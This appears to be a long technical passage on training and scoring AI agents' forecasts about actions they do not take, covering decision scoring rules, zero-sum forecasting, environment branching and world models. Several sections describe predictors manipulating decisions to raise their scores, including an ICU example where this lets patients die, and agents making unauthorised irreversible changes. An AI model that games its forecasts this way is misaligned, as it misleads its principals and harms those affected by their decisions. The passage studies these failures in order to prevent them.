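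The decision maker also has to make a binding commitment. Once the forecasts are in, the manager would rather hire the favourite every time, since hiring the other developer 5% of the time lowers the chance of finishing on time by half a percentage point. If the experts expect the manager to do that, they can lie about B again. Chen and colleagues note that the decision maker can set the probabilities after seeing the final forecasts, so long as the experts trust that every option will have some chance of being chosen and that the payment will match the probabilities used. Half a point is a small loss in hiring, but some actions are too dangerous to promise to try even occasionally. Hudson doubts that people can commit to sufficiently bad actions, and adds that they may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices.

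### Paying for a recommendation

A decision maker who won't randomise can ask an expert for just a recommendation and a forecast of its outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies which payments make the expert recommend the best option and forecast its outcome honestly when the decision maker always follows the recommendation.

Rewarding an expert only for accuracy can favor recommending a bad option whose outcome is easy to predict. In their example, the best option leads to one of $m$ outcomes with equal probability, and another option leads to a bad outcome for certain. The multi-outcome quadratic score gives an honest expert $1/m$ for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one. With ten possible outcomes, the expert scores ten times as much by recommending the bad option. The support desk has the same problem if closing an account never resolves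 a ticket. An expert who recommends closing the account and correctly predicts failure scores 1, while one who recommends a refund and correctly gives it an 80% chance of success scores 0.68 on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, a proper payment can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended option's expected utility, meaning how good the result will be for the principal on average. If an honest expert earned more from a safe option than from a gamble with the same expected utility, they would still recommend the safe option when the gamble was slightly better. The payment therefore can't depend on how spread out the outcomes are, or on the probability of any particular outcome. If the support desk counts only whether a ticket is resolved, this restriction doesn't matter, because the expected utility is the success rate. If it also cares whether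 the customer leaves, the payment can't strictly reward honesty about each probability separately.

All the proper payments amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the project. Suppose a full share pays $1 if the ticket is resolved, and the company sells fractions of a share at prices that rise steadily from $0 to $1. An expert who expects a refund to work 80% of the time buys every fraction priced below 80 cents. These 0.8 shares cost 32 cents and are worth 64 cents on average, so the expected profit is 32 cents. Recommending a question would bring only 24.5 cents. The expert therefore recommends the refund, and the company can infer the 80% from the size of the purchase. When there are several experts, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn against letting any of them bet on failure, since that expert would profit from bad advice.

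For the options not recommended, the company learns only that the expert thinks none of them is better than 80%. The forecast for closing the account could be 79% or zero. Hudson objects that this approach requires the principal's utility function, which is often hard to specify. That's a fair concern, though the principal only has to value the one outcome that occurs. The concern is more serious if an outcome can change the principal's judgement or ability to report it.

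### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal needs no utility function in the payment. Two forecasters report on every option, and each receives their own accuracy score minus the other's:

$$S_1=s(p_{1,a},y)-s(p_{2,a},y)$$

The payments are *zero-sum*, meaning that one forecaster gains what the other loses. If both are honest, each expects a payment of zero whichever option the company takes, so neither gains by steering the company towards a predictable option.

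The company also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, the company believes the more favourable forecast for each option and takes the option that then looks best. Suppose one forecaster reports 30% for refunds when the true figure is 80%. If the other reports 80%, the company gives a refund and the honest forecaster expects to win 0.5. If one forecaster claims that closing accounts works 95% of the time when the true figure is 40%, the company closes an account, and a rival who reported 40% expects to win about 0.6. Averaging the forecasts also works with two forecasters, under standard assumptions about the company's preferences, but with more than two, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the rest.

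Hudson proves that in every Nash equilibrium between the forecasters, the company takes its preferred option and gets honest forecasts for it. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so Hudson argues that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

Forecasters have no reason to lie about untaken options, but little reason to tell the truth. Hudson notes that lying is limited because a rival can promote an option to expose a bad forecast about it. This limit is stronger the closer the option is to being chosen. Questions really resolve 70% of tickets, and a rival who wants the company to ask one must report just over 80%, about 10 points too high. With the quadratic score, the rival gains only if the other forecast is further from the truth, so forecasts from 60% to 80% are safe. For closing accounts, the rival would have to exaggerate by 40 points, so any forecast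 from 0% to 80% is safe. The logarithmic score punishes extreme forecasts more heavily, but even then a forecast of 9% would be safe. Competition therefore limits errors in forecasts about close alternatives but has almost no effect on forecasts about options that look much worse.

Hudson offers two ways to get more. In one, the company takes an option on which the forecasters disagree, if there is one. This makes honesty strictly best for every option, and in equilibrium the company never has to take a bad one. But the proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If one predicts 40% for closing accounts and the other predicts 41%, the company might close an account because of that one-point difference.

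The more practical way is to randomise only over acceptable options. The company could give a refund on 95% of tickets, ask a question on 5% and never close an account. Under some conditions on how these probabilities respond to the forecasts, the agent then does strictly best by forecasting honestly for refunds and questions. This improves on the decision market, which would have to close some accounts, but it leaves the forecast for closing them unsupervised.

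### Forecasting a signal instead of the outcome

Another way to avoid randomising is to score the forecaster on something the company will see whichever action it takes. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, use a *proxy*, a signal correlated with how well an action would turn out. For example, a reviewer at the support desk might read a ticket and privately note whether a refund looks promising. The forecaster predicts this note, so the company can score the prediction even if it never gives the refund.

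In the paper's simulations, the signal is positive with probability 2/3 if the action would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail. If the action's chance of success is $q$, the chance of a positive signal is $(1+q)/3$, so an honest forecast of 60% for a positive signal corresponds to an 80% chance of success. The forecasters must have their own information related to the signal, and they must not collude with whoever supplies the signal. If the company has no signal, it can pay one adviser a share of its profit to provide one, or it can get signals from two people, rewarding them for agreeing with each other and penalizing them for agreeing blindly.

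This gives forecasters a strict incentive to predict the signal honestly, even for options that aren't taken. Converting their prediction into a forecast of the outcome requires knowing how reliable the signal is for that action. Suppose the reviewer approves of closing the account on 60% of tickets, although closing never works. Forecasters would honestly predict 60%, and the formula above would convert this into an 80% success rate. The company could discover the mistake only by closing some accounts.

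Wang and Pfeiffer tested the method in a simulation with learning programs and two possible actions. After about five million steps, the system's decisions were as good as those of a Bayesian model with access to every signal. But the principal learned to interpret the signals by trying both actions and seeing the results. The finished system can choose deterministically because it randomised during training.

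### From paid experts to trained models

These theorems concern an expert who already has beliefs and chooses reports to maximise the expected payment, including any gain from changing the decision. A model trained by gradient descent doesn't necessarily behave like this. If $q_a$ is the true success rate of option $a$ and $s(p_a,q_a)$ is the expected score of forecasting $p_a$, the overall expected score and its gradient are

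$$J=\sum_a d_a(p)\,s(p_a,q_a),\qquad \nabla J=\sum_a d_a\nabla s(p_a,q_a)+\sum_a s(p_a,q_a)\nabla d_a$$

The first sum in the gradient makes the forecasts more accurate for the options the company takes. The second shifts the company's choice towards options with high scores, which causes manipulation. Ordinary supervised training compares a forecast with a recorded outcome and treats the action as fixed, so it includes only the first sum. Reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its score includes both, because it also credits a forecast for the decision it led to. Dividing the score by $d_a$ removes the second sum, since $J$ no longer depends on the probabilities.

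Hudson illustrates the difference with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A predictor trained by gradient descent on the outcomes never settles on an answer. High predictions lead to extra care and fewer deaths, which lower the predictions until the care stops and deaths rise again. A predictor that maximised its score would report exactly 70%, just low enough to prevent the extra care, and most of these patients would die. Asking for separate predictions with and without extra care doesn't remove the incentive to prevent it. The predictor would score best by reporting 90% without the care and something even higher with it, because a 90% risk is easier to predict than a 20% one.

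Hudson lists four ways in which a model might come to act as a score maximiser even if its developers leave out the second sum:

- The model searches over possible predictions and picks the one with the highest expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent selects among models, such as competition between companies.
- A model trained on historical data generalises badly when its predictions start to affect outcomes.
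- Developers build powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training.

Hudson's experiments put the second sum in deliberately, so they don't measure how likely these possibilities are. Small networks predicted the results of eight actions for a simulated decision maker, who favoured the actions with better forecasts. With ordinary scoring, the networks became more accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a network also undid manipulation the network had already learned, and did so faster than removing the second sum.

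The main experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, so they didn't test forecasts about never-taken actions. Hudson found no major change when the decision maker ignored actions with below-median expected utility, but an action ignored in one situation could still be chosen in another and produce outcomes there.

Honest forecasts can also be wrong. Two copies of the support model that both start with the programmer's 50% estimate for closing accounts could compete under Hudson's rule, honestly report 50% and never learn the true rate. Shares in the project wouldn't correct the estimate either. Closing accounts on 5% of tickets would correct it, because the models would have outcomes to learn from as well as a reason to report honestly.

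## Executing the rejected action in a copy of the environment

If an agent works entirely in software, its developers may be able to copy that software and try a rejected action in the copy, a technique known as *branching*. Suppose the company builds a practice version of the support desk, with its own ticket database, payment system and simulated customers. The agent reaches ticket 1 and is about to ask a question. The developers can then take these steps:

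1. Save the complete state of the practice desk.
2. Make three copies of it, one per option.
3. Force a different option in each copy: a question, a refund and a closure.
4. Let the same agent finish the ticket in each copy without further interference.
5. Record whether each copy of the ticket ends up resolved.

In the original log, the row for ticket 1 was 1, unknown, unknown. After branching, the row for the practice ticket might be 1, 1, 0, and the developers can score all three of the agent's forecasts. The developers chose the action in each copy, so they can score the forecast for closing an account even though the agent would never close one. An impatient customer is equally impatient in all three copies, so hidden confounding isn't a problem.

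### What a branch measures

Of the three questions about an action not taken, branching most directly answers the one about the action average, meaning how often an action works in a given situation. Each branch is one sample. The answer also depends on the *continuation policy*, which is the policy that finishes the run after the forced action. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, write the quantity as

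$$Q_\mu(h,a)=\mathbb E\,[\,Y\mid h,\,do(a),\,\mu\,]$$

where $h$ is what the agent has seen so far, $a$ is the forced action, $\mu$ is the continuation policy and $Y$ is the final score.

Suppose a first question resolves 70% of practice tickets, a first refund resolves 80%, and nothing more can be done after a failed refund. If the agent gives up after a failed question, refunding is the better first action. If it follows a failed question with a refund that works half the time, asking first resolves 85% of tickets and is better. Only the agent's later behaviour differs between the two cases.

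Branch results therefore go out of date as the agent learns. Meng and colleagues prove a limit on how fast this can happen. If training shifts the agent's choice probabilities by at most 5 percentage points at each of ten later decisions, the average result of an action can change by at most $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 percentage points.

A branch usually doesn't answer the single-case question, because the simulated customer's reaction involves chance and each copy draws new random numbers. The developers could reuse the numbers in every copy, but then the answer would depend on how a programmer had linked them to the customer's reactions. The two mechanisms from the earlier example, in which one hidden number $u$ decides whether each action works, would still give opposite answers about the tickets where a question failed.

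Meng and colleagues do share random numbers between branches, but to reduce noise. If $D$ is the difference between two branches' outcomes, $Y^+$ and $Y^-$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(D)=\mathrm{Var}(Y^+)+\mathrm{Var}(Y^-)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y^+,Y^-)$$

When the refund and the question use separate random numbers, the variance of the difference between their outcomes is 0.16 + 0.21, or 0.37. Sharing $u$ lowers it to 0.09 under the first mechanism and raises it to 0.49 under the second. The average difference is 10 points in all three cases.

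### Ways to copy a state

The most complete method copies a whole virtual machine. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a system that saves the machine's memory, processor, device and disk state, then runs the agent's candidate actions in parallel copies. Coding agents are easier to branch because developers can restore a software project from a saved version. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) does this to compare an agent's action with a plausible alternative. Without a snapshot, developers can reset the environment and repeat the original actions up to the decision, as in *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026). Repeating the actions works only if the environment responds the same way the second time.

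Some states can't be rebuilt from a transcript alone. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a system for saving and copying agents' environments, points out that games contain state nobody could reconstruct from past screenshots. A support desk might keep a hidden fraud score for each customer, and a copy of the desk without that score could approve a refund that the real one would block.

Researchers have tested how faithful their copies are. *The Replay Gap* repeated 11,702 commands across 708 branches, and all but one gave the same return code. A return code mainly indicates whether a command succeeded, so two different states could still produce the same code. Meng and colleagues compared the restored data byte by byte, along with the next observation, and found no mismatch in nearly 40,000 restorations, though they checked only the parts of the state they had listed.

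### Why the old log can't stand in for the branch

Reusing logged runs avoids a new run for each branch, but it assumes that the later steps would have been the same. *The Replay Gap* tested this assumption on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests for the fixes. The experiment stopped a coding agent 30% or 70% of the way through a run, rebuilt its environment and let a different language model finish. This changed the continuation policy rather than forcing a single action. At each stopping point, the original model also continued in a control branch, to measure how much runs differ even without a change of model. The study took about 900 runs.

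The table gives the share of the logged steps after an early stopping point that still matched the new run, counting up to the first difference:

| Original model | Original model continues | Other model takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Small (4 billion parameters) | 27.3% | 3.2% |
| Large (14 billion parameters) | 73.8% | 8.0% |

After an early switch, at least 92% of the logged steps did not match those in the switched branch. The measure is strict, because it counts a differently worded command as a difference even if the command has the same effect. But the control branches were measured the same way and matched the log far more often.

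The paper also checked predictions of whether the switched run would fix the bug, based on the second model's own logged run on the same task. These predictions were right 97% to 100% of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. All three runs that succeeded had been predicted to fail, and both runs that had been predicted to succeed failed. Predicting failure every time would have made three errors instead of five.

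Five cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Both models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, and they ran in different compressed number formats, so part of the difference between them may come from the format. The finding about mismatched steps rests on much more data and doesn't depend on the models being good at fixing bugs. No one has yet tested how often old logs would lead a company to pick the wrong one of two capable models.

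### Training an agent to predict the next state

An expert's log shows the results of the expert's actions only. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, go back to each state in such a log and sample several other actions from the model they are about to train. They execute each one and save what comes next, such as an error message or a changed web page. The model then learns to predict these results, with the loss

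$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{(s,a,s')}\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$$

where $s$ is the state, $a$ the executed action, $s'$ the state that followed and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Unlike the imitation loss, this one penalises wrong beliefs about every alternative that the researchers executed. After this stage, the same model learns to imitate the expert as usual.

In a second method, *self-reflection*, the model sees the results of the expert's action and of an alternative, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and then trains on the explanation together with the expert's action.

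The tests covered three models in eight environments, including household tasks, travel planning, online shopping and tool use. Training on next states beat plain imitation in all 24 combinations, by between 0.9 and 18.4 points. Self-reflection also won in all 24, by between 0.6 and 15.0 points. Four of the results, as success rates:

| Environment | Model | Imitation only | With next-state prediction | With self-reflection |
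|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8% | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| TravelPlanner | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16.7% | 22.2% | 31.7% |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | Llama 3.1 8B | 80.5% | 85.9% | 85.2% |
| WebArena-Lite (websites) | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

Zhang and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the expert's action to each of the same alternatives, without showing it the alternatives' results. It reached 53.1% on WebShop, compared with 58.6% for next-state prediction and 47.3% for imitation. This suggests that the executed results helped beyond any benefit from seeing more actions. However, the preference training collapsed after a few dozen steps, so some of the gap between it and next-state prediction may come from unstable training.

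One weakness of using self-reflection to supervise beliefs is that it assumes the expert's action was better. When Zhang and colleagues sampled many alternatives per state, some also led to success, and the benefit of self-reflection levelled off. It worked best with two to four alternatives. In the support agent's case, a model trained this way could learn to argue against refunds that would have worked. Next-state prediction doesn't have this problem and kept improving as the number of alternatives grew.

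Both methods cover only the next state after an action. After a refund, that state is a message that the payment went through, which the agent could predict perfectly while being wrong about whether the customer will be satisfied. The gains in success rate are also indirect evidence about the agent's beliefs, since they measure what it did and not how accurate its forecasts for rejected actions became.

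### Running every kind of action to the end

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) followed the rejected actions to the end of the task. They used ToolSandbox, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools on behalf of a simulated user, and sorted actions into four categories: asking the user, searching for information, making a change that can be undone, and making one that can't. At each of 1,036 decision points, they made a copy of the environment for each category allowed there. In each copy, they forced the agent to use its next turn for that category, then let it finish the task freely. This produced 3,115 outcomes, 218 of them from irreversible changes.

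Each outcome has three parts: whether the task succeeded ($s$), what the interaction cost ($c$), and whether the agent made an irreversible change without permission ($r$). The *utility* of the action is $y=s-c-r$. The agent didn't change, but a separate small model, the *controller*, learned to predict the three parts for each category and to choose the category with the highest predicted utility.

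The controller's training loss has two terms. The *outcome loss* is the squared error of its predictions. The *ranking loss* compares two actions at the same decision point, where action $a$ did better than action $b$:

$$\max\big\{0,\;(y_a-y_b)-(\hat Q_a-\hat Q_b)\big\}$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the predicted utility. Suppose a refund turned out to be worth 0.6 and a question 0.5. Predictions of 0.58 for the refund and 0.62 for the question are close to these values, but they would lead the agent to ask the question, and their ranking loss is 0.14. Predictions of 0.4 and 0.3 have larger squared errors, but they rank the refund higher by the correct margin, so their ranking loss is zero. Training a controller only on the outcome loss would favour the first pair.

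Adding the ranking loss to the controller raised the average utility of its chosen actions by 0.0309, compared with the version without it, on stored outcomes from kinds of task held out of training. In a separate test, the full controller beat a simple rule, always choosing the single category that was best on the test data, by only 0.0092. Always choosing the best recorded outcome would have gained 0.1107, though that figure partly reflects lucky runs. On 89 new families of tasks, the controller's advantage over the simple rule was zero.

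The controller also seems to have learned little about when each action works, even though the developers had an executed outcome for every category. Liu and colleagues built 24 pairs of situations in which a missing fact was either in the environment, where a search would find it, or known only to the user. The controller should have searched in the first situation and asked the user in the second, but it never got both right in any pair. Across ordinary decision points, it chose to ask only 0.36% of the time.

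When the controller ran the whole task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points, and the benchmark score fell by 0.0707. One possible explanation is the continuation policy. Every training outcome came from one forced turn followed by the original agent, but the controller intervened so often that the original agent rarely got to continue. The controller's forecasts may have been correct for the training branches but misleading when it kept intervening.

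Liu and colleagues then made the controller permanently hand back control to the agent once it had proposed the same category three times in a row. Overrides fell to 23% of decision points, and the score rose by 0.0344 over the original agent. The gain is uncertain because the 95% interval across families of tasks runs from −0.0189 to 0.0804. A schedule that forced one fixed category about as often did not do clearly worse, so the learned forecasts may have contributed little to the gain. The agent also made more unauthorised irreversible changes than before.

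### One run is a noisy label

All 3,115 outcomes came from a single run per action. Liu and colleagues repeated the labelling three times with different random seeds, and the best action changed at 345 of the 725 decision points they could compare. It changed even though they ran the models at temperature zero, which always picks the most probable next word and should in theory give the same output every time.

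The control branches in *The Replay Gap* had the same problem, though how much depended on how the models ran. The small model departed from its earlier run in over 90% of control branches, and the large one in about half. Such differences can come from how a server groups requests and rounds numbers, and one changed word early in a run can change everything after it. Developers who want to know whether a forced action made a difference therefore need control branches too.

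Simple arithmetic shows how little one run per action reveals. If refunds work 80% of the time and questions 70%, and the developers run each once from the same state, then:

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the refund works (correct ranking) | 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% |
| Only the question works (wrong ranking) | 0.2 × 0.7 = 14% |
| Both work or both fail (tie) | 62% |

Measuring the 10-point difference at that state with a standard error of 5 points would take about 150 runs of each action. Noisy labels are less of a problem for training, because a model that sees many similar states averages over their labels. The controller's small advantage on familiar tasks reappeared in all three labelling runs. But an auditor checking a single forecast on a ticket can't rely on one branch.

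The ranking loss can make the noise worse. Liu and colleagues give an example in which an action is 0.1 worse than its alternative 89% of the time and 0.9 better the other 11%, so on average it is 0.01 better. The outcome loss would lead to the correct average, but the ranking loss is smallest when the model predicts that the action is 0.1 worse, because that is the more common result.

Even a quiet environment gives bad labels if the developers record the result wrongly. Liu and colleagues tried their method on τ²-bench, a benchmark of retail and airline tasks, and cut each branch off after a fixed number of turns to save money. The benchmark gives zero to any conversation that doesn't end naturally. Handing the customer over ends the conversation at once, so it was the only action that could score above zero, and the controller chose it in all 6,771 test decisions. Liu and colleagues treat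 this as a fault in their labels and draw no conclusion about the controller.

### Running only some of the branches

Meng and colleagues studied what to do when running every branch costs too much. Their agent answers questions by searching, reading and checking passages. They want the *credit* of each decision, which is how much better the chosen action does on average than an alternative drawn without looking at that choice. A predictor guesses the credit $d$ of every decision. They then branch each decision with a known probability $q$, running both the chosen action and an alternative to the end, and estimate the credit as

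$$\hat\Delta=d+\frac{S}{q}\,(D-d)$$

where $S$ is 1 if they ran the branches and 0 if not, and $D$ is the observed difference in score. This has the same form as the doubly robust estimate, but the researchers set the probabilities $q$ themselves, and never below 5%. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the predictor is poor, provided that they fixed the predictor before running the branches.

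For the support agent, suppose the true credit of choosing a refund over a question is 0.10, the predictor guesses 0, and the developers branch 20% of decisions. On the other 80%, the estimate stays at 0. On the branched ones, it is five times the observed difference, so it is −5, 0 or 5. These estimates average 0.10, but they vary a great deal. Meng and colleagues show that the variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{q}+\Big(\frac1q-1\Big)(d-\Delta)^2$$

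where $\Delta$ is the true credit. With separate random numbers in each branch, this comes to 1.85 + 0.04. A perfect predictor would remove only the 0.04. The rest comes from chance in the branches, and only running more of them, or reducing the noise in each, would lower it.

The predictor is itself a belief about the consequences of rejected actions. It is trained on the results of the branches, with each branched decision weighted by $1/q$ in the loss.

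Meng and colleagues first tested the method in an artificial environment small enough to calculate every credit exactly. They averaged the estimates over 256 repetitions at each of 2,000 decision points. The typical error of these averages was 0.116 for the predictor alone and 0.067 after the correction, though a single estimate would be much noisier.

Meng and colleagues then trained question-answering agents and counted how often an agent gave both the right answer and the complete evidence for it. The corrected method reached 56.7% on the HotpotQA dataset and 36.8% on MuSiQue, a harder one. A baseline with the same access to branches, but without the correction, scored 4.2 and 3.9 points lower. In a stricter test, both methods made a single update from the same starting model, using the same branches. The differences were 0.12 and 0.36 points, and both 95% intervals included zero. They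 think the benefit builds up over many updates, which is consistent with both results, but the stricter test doesn't confirm it.

Statistical correction can't repair wrong outcomes either. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the answer-checking program's labels, the MuSiQue score fell from 36.8% to 30.2%.

### Options that nobody branches

Developers can use branching to supervise a belief about an action only if they run that action. Suppose a task has ten decisions with three options each. Trying every rejected option once, and letting the agent continue normally afterwards, takes 20 extra runs. Trying every combination of options takes 59,049 runs in total. An agent that writes free text has far too many options for either approach, so developers have to choose which options to try.

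Often the agent chooses which alternative to execute. Zhang and colleagues sample alternatives from the model, which would never propose closing an account if it gave that action zero probability. This brings back the loop in which an agent avoids an action because of a false belief and so never gets the evidence to correct it. Liu and colleagues partly avoid this problem by forcing the agent to try every allowed category of action, but the agent still picks the specific action. If the support agent must make an irreversible change and picks a refund, the branch doesn't show what closing the account would do.

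Other methods test alternatives only after an action fails. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) tests up to four small edits to the failed action, such as changing "greater than 18" to "at least 18" in a database query. It saves the edits that improve the result as advice for later tasks. When an agent succeeds by a slow or wasteful route, the method doesn't test any alternatives, so the agent's belief that they are worse doesn't change.

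### Customers who can't be copied

The practice desk has simulated customers because nobody can save and restore a real one. Trying the options one after another isn't equivalent because it can change the state that the comparison depends on, as Pu and colleagues note. The same difficulty arises in a market, where developers can copy an exchange's software and its list of orders, but not the traders who would have reacted to a different order. Meng and colleagues accept that live services and irreversible actions require isolation or an emulator, a program that imitates the real service.

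If the customer is simulated, part of the branch's outcome is predicted rather than executed, so the branch is only as accurate as that prediction. Meng and colleagues also show that if the probabilities of what happens after each action differ from the real ones by at most $\delta$, the estimated difference between two actions can be wrong by up to $2\delta$. A simulation that is off by 10 percentage points could therefore misjudge the difference between refunds and questions by 20 points, which is twice the difference itself. Meng and colleagues could check their restored states directly because their tools were local programs, but a company can't check its simulated customers' reactions that way.

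Real customers may also respond to things that the practice desk leaves out, such as a refund that takes five days to arrive or a complaint that spreads online. The company can compare the practice desk's results for questions and refunds with those from a small randomised trial at the real desk. It has only simulated results for closures, unless it closes some real accounts.

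## Estimating the missing outcome with a learned model or an expert

If nobody can run a rejected action, even in a copy of the environment, a prediction of its result can still serve as a label. The prediction can come from a *world model*, a learned model of how an environment responds to actions, or from an expert in the field. Either way, the label is itself a belief about consequences, so it is no more reliable than the evidence behind it.

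Unlike a one-step outcome model, a world model predicts the next observation, such as a customer's reply, from the history $h_t$ and the action $a_t$:

$$\hat o_{t+1}\sim p_\theta(o\mid h_t,a_t)$$

To label the forecast for closing the account on ticket 1, the developers force a closure as the first action. The world model then generates each customer response and the agent answers it, until the simulated ticket ends. This works like branching, except that the world model replaces the environment. The developers run the simulation 100 times and use the share of resolved tickets as the training target for $b(\text{close})$.

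Extra runs reduce the noise in this target but not its bias. Suppose 90% of simulated closures succeed when the true rate is 40%. The target's standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.3 points with 10,000, but the target is centred on 90% in both cases. An agent that learns the target perfectly overestimates the success rate by 50 points, and this error does not show up in its training loss.

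### The circularity objection

A world model fit to the support log learns from 9,000 questions and 1,000 refunds but no closures, the action for which the developers most need its labels. The log would be the same whether closing always works or never does, so the model would give the same label in both cases, and that label must be wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

The label for closing therefore depends on an assumption built into the model, such as how an engineer coded the action. Training the agent on that label gives it the same assumption. Comparing the agent with the model afterwards can't test the assumption, because the two will agree whether or not it is true.

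The objection is weaker for refunds, because a model can learn from 1,000 real ones and apply what it learned to similar tickets, as long as confounding isn't a problem. It also depends on the log being the model's only source of evidence, and there are common replies to that. A language model has read about many actions during pretraining. Some rules, such as how a database deletes a record, hold whichever action an agent picks. Other agents may have taken the action that this one avoids. All of these can provide evidence, but how much they help depends on the environment.

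### Simulating a new policy with a diffusion model

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* comes close to the case the objection describes. Its world model has only 7.4 million parameters and learns each environment from between 256 and 744 recorded runs. The policy under evaluation produced none of those runs. A simulated run goes as follows:

1. An encoder turns a recorded starting observation into a list of 64 numbers.
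2. An adapter converts these numbers into a form that the new policy, a language model, can read in place of text.
3. The new policy chooses an action.
4. The world model starts from random numbers and removes noise in 50 steps, guided by the history and the action, until it has a description of the next observation.
5. Other parts of the model predict the reward and whether the run has ended. If it hasn't, the process returns to step 2.

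The method usually averages 32 such runs. The model is called a *diffusion* model because it removes noise step by step. It refines all parts of the observation together, which avoids the errors that build up when a model writes an observation word by word. Errors can still build up from one observation to the next.

In step 4, the method also pushes the predicted observation towards ones that would make the new policy's later actions more probable. This is odd, because a real customer's reply to a refund doesn't depend on which replies the agent is used to handling. But removing this feature lowered the method's rank correlation with the real results from 0.90 to 0.30 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

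The researchers checked the estimates by running the new policies in the real benchmarks, which covered question answering, science tasks, household tasks and shopping. They made five versions of each policy, which took random actions on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of steps. The rank correlation between estimated and real results averaged 0.82, where 1 means both rank the versions in the same order. The best older method, self-normalised weighting, averaged 0.48. But most of these comparisons only test whether the model detects that a policy gets worse as it becomes more random, and each correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only five versions. For one household-task policy, the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.

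The estimates were far too high as forecasts of success. These are the results for another household-task policy:

| Share of random actions | Real success rate | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0% | 79.2% |
| 25% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 78.9% |
| 75% | 2.8% | 76.7% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.8% |

The rank correlation here is 0.80, although the model estimates a 78% success rate for a policy that never succeeded. All 25 estimates that the paper lists beside real results were too high, by an average of 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may be partly because the researchers repeated successful runs five times in the training data and, for household tasks, also gave successes extra weight in the loss. The paper presents the method as a way to estimate how well a policy performs, but its main results measure only the ranking, and the researchers acknowledge that a rank correlation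 doesn't measure whether the values are right.

A company choosing between two policies may need only their ranking, but a belief about consequences is a probability, so a label that is 50 points too high would ruin it. The usual safeguard is to test the model on recorded data held back from training, but the researchers found no consistent relationship between the model's errors on that data and the errors in its policy estimates.

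### Evidence from other agents and from deployment

A much larger model can learn from what many agents have tried. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes language models trained to predict the responses of seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, websites and Android phones. The models are trained on more than 10 million recorded interaction runs, and the target is always the observation that followed the recorded action.

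This answers the circularity objection well for an action like deleting a directory. A coding agent may never have done it, but other agents have, and the command works the same way for all of them. The result of closing an account is harder to estimate because it depends on how a particular company's customers react.

The Qwen Team tests its models on recordings of five frontier models working through nine established benchmarks. A judge compares each predicted response with the real one. The recordings contain real responses only for actions that at least one of the five models executed. A good score is therefore evidence of accuracy on actions that some agent takes, including actions that another agent would reject. Testing the predictions on an action that all five avoided would require executing it.

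Recordings can't be used to check two of the proposed uses. One is simulating professional work that can't feasibly be carried out for real, for example because the operations are irreversible. The other is telling the model what should happen. In one example, the prompt specifies a computer with 2 GB of free disk space and a software installation that fails while unpacking. This may be useful practice for an agent, but the failure comes from the prompt, so it isn't evidence of what the installation would have done.

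A world model can also keep learning after deployment. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent drafts an action and the world model predicts its result. The agent sees the prediction only if the world model gave the prediction's words a high enough average probability. The agent then keeps the draft or picks another action. After execution, the system stores what happened and turns any mismatch with the prediction into a written rule for later use.

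If the agent switches to a different action, the world model makes a new prediction for that action, and the system learns only from the new prediction. It never scores the prediction for the dropped action. Suppose the support agent drafts a closure, the world model wrongly predicts an angry customer, and the agent gives a refund instead. The system learns about refunds, but the false prediction about closing stays uncorrected and can discourage the next closure too. This is the same loop of avoided actions and uncorrected beliefs, except that the error is now in the world model. The confidence threshold doesn't prevent it, because a model can be confident about an action it has never seen.

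### Checking predictions with a game's rules engine

To measure how wrong a world model is about actions not taken, researchers need an environment where they can check what those actions would have done. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* uses the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe. All players write their orders in secret, and the game's rules engine then computes the next board. The researchers replayed 33,279 recorded games and kept the 99.7% that the engine reproduced exactly.

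They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 examples. In one test the model received every player's orders. In the other it received only the orders of one player, the agent, and had to anticipate the rest. These are the shares of boards that it predicted without a single mistake:

| Phase of the game | Every player's orders given | Only the agent's orders given |
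|---|---|---|
| All phases | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Movement, where units interact | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| Retreats and adjustments | 100.0% | 40.0% |

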